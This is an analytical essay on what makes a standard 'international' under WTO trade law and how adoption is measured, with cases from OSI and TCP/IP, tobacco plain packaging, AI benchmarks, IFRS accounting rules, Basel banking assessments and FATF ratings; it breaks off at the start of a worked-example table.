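The main argument for naming bodies is that it would reduce fragmentation. Suppose three bodies each write a standard for the same battery connector, and all three follow the six principles. If only process counts, all three standards are international. Three governments can then each pick the one that suits their own manufacturers, and a company that exports to all three countries has to make three connectors. WTO members who want a list argue that competition between standards bodies causes such costs and lets protectionist industries capture regulators. They also expect more experts to take part if the work is concentrated in a few places. That is plausible for small countries. Wijkström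 and McDaniels found that governments had mentioned more than forty bodies in the TBT Committee's discussions of trade concerns up to the end of 2012, and few countries could send experts to that many.

Opponents reply that naming a body endorses all its standards, including future ones that may serve only a few members. They add that a handful of bodies could not cover every product. Weiss argues that a list would also give all bodies less reason to follow the principles, since listed bodies would keep their status anyway and others could not earn it. He also notes that the TBT Agreement refers to "relevant international standards" in the plural, which suggests that its drafters expected some subjects to have more than one.

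The process view is hard to apply because somebody has to judge the process, and the WTO does not certify standards bodies against the six principles. Assurances from a body or its supporters that it follows them are not enough. In the tuna dispute, Mexico told the panel that the dolphin programme complied with the 2000 decision, but the Appellate Body later found that the programme was not open to all WTO members. Checking a process may take weeks and require records that the body never published.

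Both sides also have commercial reasons for their positions. Weiss accused the EU of trying to "internationalize" its regional standards and called this the greatest single cause of regulatory divergence in the world, but he gave no figures. The American approach keeps American standards bodies eligible.

The process side has the better argument about what "international" means. Anyone who draws up a list needs a reason to include ISO and leave out another body, and a good reason would have to cite who can take part in ISO's work and how ISO reaches decisions. The fragmentation argument still holds, because it is about how many standards regulators should have to choose from. A government could consistently accept that ten bodies make international standards and still tell its regulators to use standards from only three of them.

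### Scoring a consortium

Suppose the university group hands its 500-request safety test to a consortium, which turns it into a standard. Any organisation in the world may join for $40,000 a year. The consortium has 60 members, of which 44 are companies from one country and none is from a developing country. All meetings are in English. Each member has one vote, and a text needs two-thirds of the votes to pass.

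The consortium published its work programme and a free draft in English, accepted comments from anyone for 60 days, and approved the standard by 42 votes to 18. It plans a review after three years. An ISO committee is working on the same subject, but the consortium has not contacted it.

| Principle | Evidence | Score | Where judgement comes in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency | Work programme, free draft, 60 days for comments | Mostly met | Whether a draft in English alone is easily accessible everywhere; whether the drafters answered the comments |
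| Openness | Anyone may join, for $40,000 a year | Doubtful | Whether the fee keeps out some countries' standards bodies |
| Impartiality and consensus | A vote of 42 to 18; 44 members from one country | Doubtful | Who voted against, and what the drafters did about their objections |
| Effectiveness and relevance | A review date | Unknown | Whether the requests suit other languages and legal systems |
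| Coherence | No contact with the ISO committee | Not met | Whether the two documents would really overlap |
| Development dimension | High fee, one language, no assistance, no members from developing countries | Not met | Very little |

The fee is the hardest item to judge. It is the same for everyone, but a national standards body with a $400,000 budget would spend a tenth of it on this one membership, while the cost would be trivial for a large AI company. A reduced fee for poorer countries would help the consortium's case much more if some of them had joined by paying it.

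Two-thirds of 60 is 40, so the 44 companies from one country can approve a text without any support from abroad. Those companies may be competitors who seldom agree, so it matters how the votes were divided. If all 16 foreign members and two of the 44 voted against the standard, the result would be 42 to 18, and the document would have no foreign support. The same result would be much less worrying if the 18 opponents came from several countries, including the home country, and the drafters had revised the text twice to meet their objections. The EU avoids part of this problem. When the European Commission requests a standard, only representatives of national standards bodies may decide to approve it, so companies cannot approve it by themselves.

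The scores should not be added up, because WTO law makes openness part of the definition of an international standardizing body, and good marks for transparency cannot make up for a fee that shuts countries out. A failure on coherence is only one piece of evidence about recognition. All six principles count under the American trade agreements that use them as their test, but none counts under the EU regulation, because the consortium is not ISO, IEC or ITU. If ISO took over the text and approved it unchanged, the text would immediately become an international standard under the regulation, but a checker who judges by process would still have to look at how ISO's committee had handled it.

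## Whether recommendation or actual use makes a standard international

Under the European Union's regulation, the consortium's safety test would be an international standard if ISO approved it, even if no company ever ran it. Without such approval, it would not be one even if every AI company in the world ran it. Either result can seem strange, depending on what one thinks standards are for.

The definitions annexed to the WTO's *Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade* apply only "for the purposes of this Agreement" (Article 1.2). An engineer or a journalist may use the word "international" differently, but needs a reason for doing so. The two main possible reasons are that the people a standard affects had a chance to shape it, and that people in many countries rely on it.

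### The argument from participation

A standard restricts people who did not write it. Under the TBT Agreement, a government that wants to regulate kettle plugs has to base its rule on the international standard, and manufacturers have to meet that rule. According to the participation argument, this is fair only if the people it restricts, or someone acting for them, could have influenced the text. Approval or recommendation by a body that any country may join gives them that chance, even if some do not take part. Popularity does not give them that chance, since a small firm may use a file format because all its customers do, without having had any say in it.

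The European Union took this position in the tuna dispute. The WTO Appellate Body quoted the EU's view that recognition gives a body's documents "the necessary legitimacy to justify their potentially far-reaching effects". In the TBT Committee's review of 2000, WTO members had also argued on practical grounds that bodies with open, impartial and transparent procedures were more likely to write standards that work around the world. For example, a committee that includes engineers from humid countries is less likely to overlook corrosion.

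Approval also has a date, so a regulator that needs to know whether it must now start from a certain document can check a body's records. Use usually grows gradually, so nobody can name the day a widely used document became international.

The claim that the people affected had a say is the weak point. Glinski (2014), in *Competing Transnational Regimes under WTO Law*, describes the long chain between voters and an international rule. Voters elect a parliament, which has limited control over the government, whose officials negotiate largely out of public view. Once they have agreed on a text, it is hard to change, even if voters change their minds. Glinski concludes that a private standard can be more legitimate than one negotiated by states if it better reflects the interests of those affected. On this view, participation still matters, but official bodies lose their privileged position.

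Glinski also thinks that the participation required should depend on what the standard does. Under Article 2.5, a standard protects a regulation from challenge, which mostly disadvantages businesses, so it may be enough for businesses to be represented in setting the standard. Under Article 2.4, a standard can limit what a parliament does to protect, for example, the environment, so it has to reflect that public interest as well. This distinction is sensible as policy but harder to defend as a reading of the treaty, because both articles use the phrase "relevant international standards" and a panel would have to give it two meanings.

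### The argument from coordination

The argument for actual use starts from the purpose of standards. Maidana-Eletti (2014), in *International Food Standards and WTO Law*, lists functions of standards such as reducing risk, making markets more predictable and making information easier for buyers and sellers to get. A document can serve these functions only if people follow it.

Use matters a lot for some standards, such as message formats, because each new user can exchange messages with every existing one. If $n$ organisations use the same format, $n(n-1)/2$ pairs can exchange messages, so ten users make 45 pairs and a hundred make 4,950. Approving the format does not add any pairs unless more organisations start using it.

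Suppose an open body has approved format A, but everyone uses format B. A new company that chooses A cannot exchange messages with anyone, however fair the body's process was, so it should choose B. A new company in any other country has the same reason to choose B, and on the coordination argument, that is all it means for B to be international.

Approval can still start adoption when nobody has chosen a format yet, because it gives each company a reason to expect that others will choose A. A supporter of the coordination argument can accept that approval is often the best way to bring about common use, while maintaining that the use is what makes a standard international.

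Defining an international standard by its use requires a minimum number of countries and a minimum level of reliance on the standard. Few people would call a format shared by two companies in neighbouring countries an international standard, and a format shared by a thousand companies in one country isn't one either. Better methods of counting cannot determine what the two minimums should be.

### OSI and the Internet

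Computer networks provide the clearest historical test, because the approved standards competed with the widely used ones. ISO and other standards bodies developed Open Systems Interconnection (OSI), a plan for a comprehensive set of network standards. *The Internet That Wasn't* (Russell, 2013) dates the plan to the late 1970s. TCP/IP, the set of protocols that Internet computers use to address and deliver data, came out of research for the US Defense Department.

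OSI had strong official support. According to the Internet Hall of Fame (2015), almost every government actively opposed adoption of the Internet, which they saw as a non-standard American technology. Most European governments and the European Commission would not fund research on it. Even in the United States, the Commerce Department supported a directive, GOSIP, that required the government's computer purchases to include OSI. The Internet Hall of Fame honours people who built the Internet, so its account may overstate the opposition they faced, but the purchasing rule shows that official support for OSI extended to policy.

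OSI may also have had the better claim to being international if judged by participation. *A revolution in Internet point-of-view* (Crocker, 2026) quotes Andrew Sullivan's summary of a later book by Russell. According to that summary, OSI's old-fashioned governance was in an important sense more open than the work that led to TCP/IP, whose designers had only one customer to satisfy.

People ended up using TCP/IP rather than OSI anyway. *OSI*, a participant's message to an Internet history mailing list, attributes this mainly to the fact that TCP/IP had useful code in operation, while OSI had it only on a very small scale and under strict conditions. The writer adds that OSI was far more complicated and still incomplete. He sat on the Internet's engineering steering group at the time, so he is hardly neutral, but nobody disputes the outcome.

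Another message from the list, *GOSIP & compliance*, describes a different problem with OSI's transport layer, which manages the delivery of data between two computers. OSI offered several options for this layer, but none was compulsory and they did not work with one another. Products built to the versions used by ITU's telephone and telegraph committee, the US government and IBM could therefore all comply with OSI and still be unable to exchange data. Counting compliant products would have shown wide adoption but not the lack of coordination. The same could happen with a safety test if developers all reported using it but ran it under different protocols.

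The Internet's engineers had built a network without ISO's approval, but they still expected a fair process when someone chose a protocol for them. In 1992 they were looking for a successor to their addressing protocol, and one candidate, CLNP, came from OSI. The steering group member thought it had a reasonable chance. The engineers' frustration with how the Internet's governing board used its authority came to a head when the board selected CLNP before they had finished their evaluation.

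Around 1990, either OSI or TCP/IP could be called the international standard, depending on why someone needed the label. A government that wanted to know which documents had come from recognised standards bodies would have chosen OSI, while a university that wanted to exchange data with colleagues abroad would have found TCP/IP more useful.

### The tobacco guidelines

A recommendation from an international body is not necessarily a standard. The TBT Committee referred in its deliberations to "international standards, guides and recommendations", as if these were different things. The dispute over Australia's plain packaging law shows how a body can recommend something without making it a standard.

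In November 2008, the parties to the WHO's tobacco control treaty approved two sets of guidelines that recommended plain packaging in mild terms. Tobacco in Australia's *WHO FCTC in an Australian context* quotes paragraph 46 of the packaging guidelines, under which parties "should consider adopting" measures to restrict or prohibit logos, colours and brand images. A country could follow that paragraph by considering the measures carefully, even if it then rejected them.

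In 2011, Australia became the first country to require plain packaging, and its government presented the law partly as a way to meet its treaty obligations. The United Kingdom, New Zealand, France, Norway and Ireland later passed similar laws. Several countries therefore used the recommendation, though they were a small share of the treaty's roughly 180 parties.

The WTO panel nevertheless held that the guidelines were not for "common and repeated use", because their purpose was to help countries carry out a treaty obligation. The McCabe Centre's *The Australia* (2021) adds that the panel focused on the paragraphs about plain packaging, which left each party some freedom to suit its own circumstances, so two countries could follow the advice and end up with different packs.

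The finding is narrow. The Center for Inter-legality Research's *Australia — Plain Packaging* (2019) quotes the panel as saying that Australia "has not demonstrated" that the guidelines are a standard "with respect to tobacco plain packaging". The panel did not rule on the guidelines' other advice, and another government might bring better evidence.

The panel's point about flexibility is not enough to support its conclusion. The TBT Agreement's definition of a standard includes "guidelines", which nearly always leave some choices open, and a performance standard for fire doors lets the manufacturer choose the material. The panel must therefore have relied heavily on the link to a binding treaty obligation. Oddly, this means a recommendation may have a weaker claim to be a standard because governments have made a stronger commitment to the goal behind it.

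Other panels had been less strict. According to Maidana-Eletti, the panel in a dispute over clove cigarettes mentioned that it was aware of international standards to curb smoking under the same treaty, though nobody had asked it to decide the point. The University of Groningen's *The WTO Plain Packaging Reports* notes that the guidelines had been treated in earlier WTO disputes as a sign of a "growing consensus" in favour of stronger tobacco control. Such a consensus is some evidence of international support, but it does not make the guidelines a standard.

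The panel still used the treaty and its guidelines as evidence, including when it considered, under a different WTO agreement, whether plain packaging unjustifiably burdened trademarks. On that question, it found that Australia's reasons were all the more important because the country was acting in line with a widely ratified treaty.

Honduras appealed against this use of the treaty. As Zhou points out, only Australia and Honduras among the parties to the dispute had joined it. Cuba had signed without ratifying, and the Dominican Republic and Indonesia had done neither. Zhou argues that if Australia had used the treaty to excuse a breach of WTO law, it would have mattered whether the other countries were bound by it. But a panel can also use a treaty as a point of reference when it judges whether a measure is reasonable, and the other countries do not need to have joined it for that purpose.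 This could matter most to poorer countries, which may have little local research and depend on international recommendations to justify their rules. They could cite these recommendations as evidence without having to prove that they are standards.

### Four combinations

Here "recommended" includes approval, since the participation argument accepts either from an open body.

| Case | Example | If participation decides | If use decides |
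|---|---|---|---|
| Recommended and used | The plain packaging guidelines, once several countries had followed them | International | International, if enough countries count as "many" |
| Recommended but little used | OSI around 1990 | International | Not international |
| Used but not recommended | TCP/IP around 1990 | Not international | International |
| Neither | A new safety test that only its makers have run | Not international | Not international |

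The top row includes the document that a WTO panel refused to call a standard, even though both arguments lead to the same answer for that row. These arguments concern whether a document is international, and neither establishes that it is a standard. A checker who has found wide support and wide use still has to read the text to determine its purpose.

A document can also move between rows without any change to its text. From 2008 until Australia passed its law in 2011, no country had put the plain packaging recommendation into national law. Its status stayed the same throughout under the participation argument, but under the coordination argument it became more international each time another parliament passed such a law, and it could become less so if parliaments repealed their laws.

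### Reference objects in metrology

In metrology, the science of measurement, a "standard" is instead something that people compare other things with. An international measurement standard is one recognised by the signatories to an international agreement and intended for worldwide use. The best-known example is a platinum-iridium cylinder kept near Paris, which defined the kilogram from 1889 to 2019. National laboratories compared their own copies with it, and scale manufacturers relied on those laboratories.

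This definition depends on recognition and purpose, not on how many people use the standard or whether every country can sign the agreement. Under a similar WTO rule, the dolphin-safe definition in the tuna case would have faced a different problem. The rules on joining the dolphin agreement would not have mattered, because its parties had recognised the definition. But the definition applied only to part of the Pacific, so it could hardly be said to serve the world.

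The 500 requests in the university group's safety test are more like the cylinder than a rule book. They are useful because everyone can measure models against the same items, and changing the items spoils the comparison. They do not specify how to build a model, just as the cylinder did not specify how to build a scale. So for test items, it makes sense to ask who keeps the official copy, who recognises it, and whether they intend it for everyone.

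The comparison fails first because the cylinder defined the kilogram, so its mass had to be exactly one kilogram, whereas no set of requests defines harmfulness. Branford and Kraft (2026), in *The Benchmark Trap*, contrast benchmarks with rulers and scales because benchmarks measure abstract qualities indirectly. They cite a review of 445 benchmarks for language models, in which more than half used a contested definition of the quality they were meant to measure, or none. Almost half had no reported argument or evidence that they measured it. Governments could sign an agreement recognising 500 requests and still disagree about what a low failure rate means.

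A second difference is that a developer can train a model on the benchmark's test items, deliberately or by accident, and the model's score may then reflect memorization. Weighing a bag of flour does not make it heavier the next time. The cylinder and its copies drifted apart by only about 50 millionths of a gram over a century, but a leaked set of test items can lose its value in one training run.

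Benchmarks may also depend on a particular scoring tool. RealToxicityPrompts tests whether models produce hateful or toxic text, using an automated scoring service called Perspective API. Branford and Kraft report that the service is due to close. Evaluators will then have to score new models another way and, unlike a laboratory replacing a broken scale, may be unable to compare the new results with older ones, even though the prompts are the same.

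### Market power, empty advice and the value of use as evidence

Critics of the coordination argument say that wide use may show only who has power. Branford and Kraft make this case about AI benchmarks. They write that benchmarks become de facto standards as people use them to decide which models to develop or deploy, and that many popular ones come from elite Western institutions. They cite an analysis of 20 sets of test questions that found several had too many questions about men and Western places. They also object that OpenAI funded FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark made by Epoch AI, and that neither organization disclosed this until OpenAI announced a model with a high score on it. Even if every developer used such a test, that would not show that developers elsewhere had any influence over it.

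A defender of use can fairly reply that powerful companies get their way in committees too, so approval does not prove fairness. The message on GOSIP describes company representatives on ISO's committees who wanted their own protocols in the standard and were willing to delay approval until they got them. Still, someone who loses in an open committee can object on the record and try again at the next review, while someone who dislikes a de facto standard may have nobody to complain to. Market power is therefore a good reason not to impose duties on people merely because a standard is popular, but not a reason to deny that people use it.

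The opposite complaint is that a recommendation can have little practical effect, as was the case with much of the support for OSI. But every new standard starts with no users. If governments had to start only from standards already in wide use, they could not use an international standard to agree on a rule before their industries had settled on incompatible ones. Ten years without users is more worrying, because it suggests that the standard may not suit its purpose. A government that wanted to depart from the standard could cite this lack of use when arguing that it is ineffective or inappropriate.

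The most useful compromise is to treat use as evidence that others recognise a body's work, without making it the criterion for whether a standard is international. This fits the Appellate Body's approach in the tuna case. The strength of the evidence depends on why people use the standard. If a national standards body examines three rival tests and chooses one, its choice shows some confidence in the people who made that test. Use is weaker evidence when a developer runs the test mainly to keep a large customer that demands the score.

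For the university group's test, the journalist should therefore ask the five developers why they chose it. If they all compared it with other tests and preferred it, that is better evidence of recognition than five scores alone. It still would not show that governments or national standards bodies recognise the group's work, and gaining more users would not give other countries the right to join the group.

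## Measuring adoption by countries

To check the claim "sixty countries have adopted the standard", a reader needs to know what was counted as a country, how many countries there were to count, the date of the count, and what qualified as adoption. The person counting should settle these four points before looking at the evidence, because each can change the result substantially, and someone who settles them afterwards may be tempted to choose whatever gives the better number.

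### Unit, denominator, date and level

For most rules, it makes sense to count jurisdictions rather than countries. Hong Kong writes its own banking rules, and the European Union writes many rules for all 27 of its members at once. The unit still has to be stated, because the same members can be counted in different ways. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision is a group of central banks and bank supervisors that sets minimum standards for banks. Its *RCAP Jurisdictional assessments* (2025) puts the membership at 28 jurisdictions but lists only 20, because the EU countries on the Committee share one entry.

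According to the Basel Committee, 47 per cent of its member jurisdictions had finished implementing Basel III, its current set of standards, by the end of September 2026. The figure excludes Russia, whose information dates from 2021, and would be consistent with nine of the other 19 entries having finished. Counting each EU country separately would give a different percentage.

The denominator of an adoption rate is the group that could have adopted the standard. The IFRS Foundation is a non-profit organisation whose board writes accounting standards for companies' published accounts. Its report *Use of IFRS Standards around the world* (2018) found that 144 of the 166 jurisdictions it examined, or 87 per cent, required the standards. The rate was 75 per cent among the G20 economies, and the jurisdictions that required the standards produced 47 per cent of world GDP. The GDP share is so much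 lower largely because the United States makes its own listed companies follow American accounting rules. All three rates are correct, but an investor would probably care most about the share of GDP, and a diplomat about the share of governments.

A count of adoptions should include the edition of the standard and the date each jurisdiction was checked, because both the standard and national rules change.

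A country can adopt a standard in text, in law or in practice. A national standards body adopts it in text by publishing or endorsing it. A government adopts it in law by requiring or permitting people to follow it. People adopt it in practice by following it. Each level needs its own count because a jurisdiction can reach one without reaching the one before it. For example, a parliament can cite an international standard that its national standards body never published, and companies can follow a standard that their government opposes, as the early users of the Internet's protocols did in Europe.

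### Text: identical, modified and not equivalent

For the first level, ISO/IEC's Guide 21-1 sorts national standards by how closely they correspond to the international one. A national standard is identical if it has the same technical content, structure and wording, apart from small editorial changes such as correcting misprints, replacing decimal commas with decimal points, writing "elevators" for "lifts", or adding an annex of advice. It is modified if it departs from the technical content but identifies and explains each departure, and keeps a structure that readers can easily compare with the original. It is not equivalent if it differs in content and structure without clearly identifying the changes, or if it keeps only a minority of the international provisions. The guide counts only identical and modified standards as adoptions.

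One of the guide's examples is an ISO standard for testing gold coatings, which exposes samples to an industrial atmosphere at 25 °C and 75 per cent relative humidity. A country that reprints the standard with a new cover and a national foreword has an identical standard. If its standards body changes the conditions to 40 °C and 80 per cent to suit a hot and humid climate, and lists the change with the reason, the standard is modified. If the body instead rewrites the document in its own format and includes the new conditions without comment, the standard is not equivalent, and the country is not counted as an adopter. Laboratories would run the same test under the last two versions, which are classified differently only because readers of the modified one can see what changed.

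The guide gives a practical reason for not counting a country that doesn't list its deviations from the standard. People keep asking whether a visible deviation is still necessary, so it tends to disappear, but a hidden one can survive long after the reason for it has gone. Also, without a list of deviations, nobody measuring adoption can tell how much of the international standard is left.

Identical standards also satisfy the guide's "vice versa principle", which means that whatever is acceptable under the international standard is acceptable under the national one, and the reverse. A modified standard doesn't satisfy it, even if the country has only made the standard stricter. Suppose the international standard requires a fire door to hold back flames for 30 minutes and the national one requires 45. Every door that passes the national test also passes the international test, but a manufacturer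 can't sell a door that lasts 35 minutes in that country. Two modified standards may also conflict, since each country has made its own changes.

A "modified" adoption may differ from the international standard by one deleted table row, as in the guide's example of a national tyre test that leaves out reinforced tyres, or by altered requirements in a dozen clauses. Even an otherwise word-for-word copy counts as modified if it replaces a standard it refers to with a national document that isn't identical. So a count should report modified adoptions separately, and anyone interested in a particular requirement should read the list of deviations to see whether the country kept it.

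Evidence of adoption by countries is in national catalogues, which should mark each standard as identical (IDT), modified (MOD) or not equivalent (NEQ) to the international one. An identical adoption may carry the international number, as in "XYZ ISO 6051" for country XYZ's version of ISO 6051, but the guide allows a modified adoption only a national number. Searching the reference numbers for "ISO" would therefore miss modified adoptions. Searching the full entries can also return standards that are not equivalent, such as the guide's sample entry for a national standard on divers' watches, which mentions ISO 6425 but is marked NEQ.

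The year in a standard's number can also be misleading. The British standard BS ISO 10044:1995 was published in 1997 but carries the year of the international edition, while the Dutch NEN ISO 11054:1997 carries its own year of publication, although it is identical to an international standard from 1993. Some adoptions may barely appear in a catalogue. A standards body can endorse an international standard through a notice in an official bulletin, without printing the text or giving it a national number, and according to the guide, such an adoption may be hard to trace.

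### Law: required and permitted

Evidence for the second level comes from laws and regulations. The most useful public record of this kind is the IFRS Foundation's *Use of IFRS Standards by jurisdiction*, because the Foundation asks the same questions about every jurisdiction. The record now has complete profiles of 170 jurisdictions.

According to a presentation by the IFRS Foundation, the profiles record whether a jurisdiction requires or only permits the standards, whether this applies to unlisted companies too, and whether it covers only consolidated accounts, which treat a group of companies as one business. They also record who endorses the standards and under what legal authority, and whether the jurisdiction has removed options or made other changes.

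The Foundation's headline count treats the standards as "required" in a jurisdiction if all or most of its domestic "publicly accountable entities" (listed companies and financial institutions) have to use them. Other businesses there may not use them at all. "Permitted" means that companies may use the standards but can choose other rules, so it doesn't show how many do. For example, two countries that each have 300 listed companies and permit the standards have the same legal status, even if 290 companies use them in one country and two in the other. Adding "permitted" jurisdictions to "required" ones therefore gives a larger total that is a much weaker measure of actual use.

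The latest figure, from the IFRS Foundation's *Accounting Standards Advisory Forum*, is that more than 140 jurisdictions require the standards. If all of them are among the 170 with profiles, the rate is at least 82 per cent. This does not show that adoption has fallen from 87 per cent in 2018, because "more than 140" could easily mean 144, the number that year, or several more.

The number of jurisdictions requiring the standards can rise because more jurisdictions are profiled, even if none has changed its rules. In an earlier count, 114 of 138 profiled jurisdictions required the standards, or 83 per cent. By 2018 the Foundation had added 28 profiles, and the number of jurisdictions with a requirement had risen by 30. If the Foundation removed no profiles, at least two of the original 138 must have introduced a requirement. The other 28 may already have had one at the time of the earlier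 count, but had not yet been profiled.

Some jurisdictions in the total have adopted less of the standards than others. The IFRS Foundation's *Who uses IFRS Standards* (2020) explained that the 144 included Australia, New Zealand, Hong Kong and South Korea, which had adopted the standards nearly word for word as national standards. They also included Venezuela, which used the 2008 edition, and Myanmar, which used the 2010 edition. Others had no stock exchange, so a rule for listed companies would have applied to nobody there, though a rule for banks could still apply. The EU had exempted companies from part of the standards, but this affected fewer than two dozen banks out of some 8,000 companies. The edition in use and the number of companies affected by any changes show more about how companies prepare their accounts than a strict classification, which would label the EU's version modified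 and Australia's close to identical.

Careless readers can also mistake the number of jurisdictions surveyed for the number that have adopted a standard. A March 2026 version of Wikipedia's *International Financial Reporting Standards* stated that 169 jurisdictions required or permitted the standards, and then gave 169 as the number surveyed. The United States, for example, has a profile in the survey but does not let its domestic listed companies use the international standards instead of American accounting rules.

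The IFRS Foundation uses looser wording for its newer standards on sustainability reporting. Its *Use by jurisdiction* (2026), last updated in November, describes progress towards "adoption or other use" of them. This wording is reasonable for a mixed picture, but a count of adopters should leave out "other use" or report it separately. For accounting standards, the Foundation's *Adoption and copyright* prohibits a jurisdiction that is still aligning its own standards with the international ones from claiming that the two are equivalent.

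Few other standards have such profiles. For most, someone checking adoption has to search each jurisdiction's laws for the standard's number, including the national number if the country has a modified version, and then read the passage to see how the law uses the standard. The law might make it compulsory, offer it as one way to comply, or only mention it in a preamble.

### How the Basel Committee grades banking rules

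A law can cite a standard and still depart from it, and people can ignore the law. The Basel Committee's assessments examine the first problem in detail. The Committee's decisions have no legal force, so it depends on its members to put its standards into national rules (Basel Committee, 2025).

The Basel Committee's monitoring has two parts, the first of which relies on members reporting their own progress. At the end of September 2026, three quarters of members had published rules adopting all the final Basel III standards, and 47 per cent required banks to apply them all. The intended starting date was 1 January 2023. The revised rules on credit risk, the risk that borrowers fail to repay, were in force in around 85 per cent of member jurisdictions. The adoption rate therefore depends on whether adoption means having published the whole package, having it all in force, or having one important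 part in force.

In the second part, experts from other members compare a jurisdiction's rules with the Basel text line by line. The Basel Committee's *Regulatory Consistency Assessment Programme (RCAP) Handbook for jurisdictional assessments* (2025) tells them to look for differences in substance, since a rule can use other words and have the same effect. They then estimate how much the differences matter, using data from banks that normally hold at least 60 per cent of the relevant banking assets. The grade depends on the combined effect on financial stability or on fair competition between banks in different countries:

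| Grade | Combined effect of the differences |
|---|---|
| Compliant | None |
| Largely compliant | Limited |
| Partially non-compliant | Significant |
| Non-compliant | Severe, or the jurisdiction has not adopted the standards |

Until October 2025 the third grade was called "materially non-compliant". The Committee renamed it to make the order of the grades clearer, so older and newer reports use different names for the same grade.

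A country's overall grade can hide a weak component. In a 2014 assessment, described in American Banker's *U.S. Mostly Complying with Basel Regime*, the United States was compliant on seven of 13 components and largely compliant on four. It received the second-lowest grade for its rules on securitization (bundling loans into tradable securities) and its standard method for market risk, but its overall grade was "largely compliant". The handbook now advises assessors to set the overall grade no more than one step above the worst component's, and the American result would fit that advice. The Basel Committee (2025) also graded the United Kingdom "largely compliant" on two standards, one on stable funding for banks and one on large exposures to a single borrower.

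Banks have objected to how the system treats strict rules. Under Basel III, a bank that uses its own risk models may not reduce its capital requirement below 72.5 per cent of what the standard formula gives. In the ABA Banking Journal (2025), the American Bankers Association, which lobbies for US banks, said it expected American regulators to set this floor at 100 per cent. It complained that assessors could still find the United States non-compliant because of technical differences elsewhere in its rules, and wanted them to give more weight to the overall strength of a country's rules.

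Under the handbook, a stricter rule counts as compliant but can't make up for a weaker one elsewhere. A grade for adoption should describe how closely national rules follow the standard, and it wouldn't do that if a high floor could offset a missing rule on market risk. The association's view is reasonable if the aim is to identify the safest banking system.

The assessments are very good evidence about law but only indirect evidence about what banks do. Under the handbook, assessors who find a rule compliant are not expected to verify that banks follow it, and other reviews cover the quality of supervision.

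### FATF's separate ratings for law and results

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering and terrorist financing, rates countries on technical compliance and effectiveness. Technical compliance is whether a country has the laws, powers and procedures that FATF's 40 Recommendations call for. FATF rates the country on each Recommendation as compliant, largely compliant, partially compliant or non-compliant. Effectiveness is how well the country's system achieves 11 outcomes, such as detecting and punishing money laundering, and FATF rates each as high, substantial, moderate or low. FATF's *Handout 5th Round Methodology* explains that it rates effectiveness because, although sound laws are important, it is more important that countries use them and get results.

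Ratings for technical compliance and effectiveness can be far apart. In 2022 FATF published a review of about 120 evaluations. CoinGeek, a news site about digital currencies, reported the review's headline figures as 76 per cent for technical compliance, up from 36 per cent in 2012, and 21 per cent for effectiveness.

CoinGeek described the first of these percentages as the share of countries that had satisfactorily implemented the Recommendations. But Lewis (2022), a former FATF executive secretary, pointed out in *Everything you need to know about the outcomes from a busy week* that FATF doesn't give countries a single compliance rating, and called the figure the product of "creative spin". By his reading of the full table, only four jurisdictions, about 3 per cent of those evaluated, were compliant or largely compliant on all 40 Recommendations: the Cayman Islands, Macau, Malta and Uruguay.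 Malta was on FATF's "grey list" of countries under increased monitoring at the time, so doubts remained about its results despite the high ratings for its laws.

Newer figures show the same gap. According to the law firm Nyman Gibson Miralis, FATF's 2024–25 annual report put technical compliance above 75 per cent in all major areas of its work. But in July 2025 FATF reported that 69 per cent of the jurisdictions assessed had major or structural deficiencies in investigating, prosecuting and convicting people who finance terrorism.

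Countries can pass a standard into law without enforcing it, as FATF's "Travel Rule" shows. The rule requires firms that transfer crypto-assets to collect the identities of the sender and the recipient and pass them on. In July 2026 FATF (2026) reported that 83 per cent of surveyed jurisdictions had passed laws to implement it, up from 73 per cent a year earlier. *FATF Finds Travel Rule Enforcement Lagging in 2026 VASP Update* (Richard M., 2026) reports that 91 jurisdictions had such a law, and that 55 of them had never taken any supervisory or enforcement action over it, such as issuing a finding or a directive. The other 36, or 40 per cent, had. Richard M., whose employer sells identity checks, therefore overstates the problem when he says that "almost none" enforce the rule, but the gap between passing the law and enforcing it is large.

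His article also says that 147 jurisdictions answered the survey. The 91 with a law are only 62 per cent of 147, so the 83 per cent must refer to a smaller group of about 110. FATF probably left out jurisdictions that ban such firms, because those jurisdictions have less need for a rule about how the firms operate. Applying the 83 per cent to all 147 would give 122 jurisdictions with a law, which is 31 too many.

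The technical and effectiveness ratings are also updated at different times. In FATF's *4th Round Ratings* (2025), Australia's technical ratings changed in 2018 and again in 2024, when the rating for correspondent banking (services that banks provide to foreign banks) rose from non-compliant to compliant. All 11 of its effectiveness ratings still dated from April 2015. Comparing the two sets would mean judging recent laws against results from a decade earlier, and the delay could account for some of the apparent gap.

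A new round of evaluations has begun under a revised method. By 26 May 2026, FATF's *Consolidated assessment ratings under the 2022 Methodology* (2026) had results for seven jurisdictions. On the first six outcomes, they received 24 high or substantial ratings out of 42, and none of the seven was rated high or substantial on all six. Seven early results under a different method can't show that the world has improved, even though the share looks better than the 21 per cent of 2022. FATF's *Consolidated assessment ratings* (2026) keeps the ratings from the old and new methods in separate tables.

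Effectiveness also differs somewhat from putting a standard into practice. A country could apply every Recommendation conscientiously and still convict few launderers because criminals had found new methods. A poor rating may also partly reflect poor records, since FATF expects each country to demonstrate its results. A low rating is a good reason to doubt that a country applies the standards fully, but readers need the written report to see which requirements it neglects.

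### Counting certificates

For standards aimed at organisations, certificate counts are another indication of use in practice. The best-known source is the ISO Survey, an annual count of valid certificates for management system standards such as ISO 9001, which sets requirements for how an organisation manages quality. Separate certification bodies, not ISO, audit organisations and issue the certificates, and the survey compiles their figures by country.

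A certificate is stronger evidence than a law or a catalogue entry in one respect, because an outside auditor has examined a particular organisation. But the survey covers only standards that organisations get certified to, which excludes most ISO standards, including those for test methods, vocabulary and product dimensions. Every factory in a country could use a standard for screw threads without adding to the total.

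Even for ISO 9001, the survey misses organisations that follow the standard without paying for an audit, as well as certificates from bodies that do not report. The total can therefore fall when a large certification body sends no data, even if no organisation gives up its certificate. The total may also differ from the number of certified organisations or sites, because one company may hold several certificates and one certificate may cover 50 sites.

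Calculating an adoption rate from the survey also requires knowing how many organisations could reasonably use the standard. A country with 2,000 certificates has a high rate if there are 10,000 such organisations and a very low rate if there are a million. The result may have nothing to do with the government, since many companies seek certificates because their customers demand them. The survey is best for rough comparisons over time, provided the same certification bodies reported each year.

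### A worked example

In a hypothetical example, 100 jurisdictions could adopt an international standard for smoke alarms. In 60 of them, the national standards body has published a standard based on it. Of these national standards, 40 are identical to the international one, 15 are modified and 5 are not equivalent. Laws in 25 of the 100 jurisdictions cite the international standard. Outside assessors have examined 10 jurisdictions and found that 6 apply the standard in full.

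| Measure | Result | How to report it |
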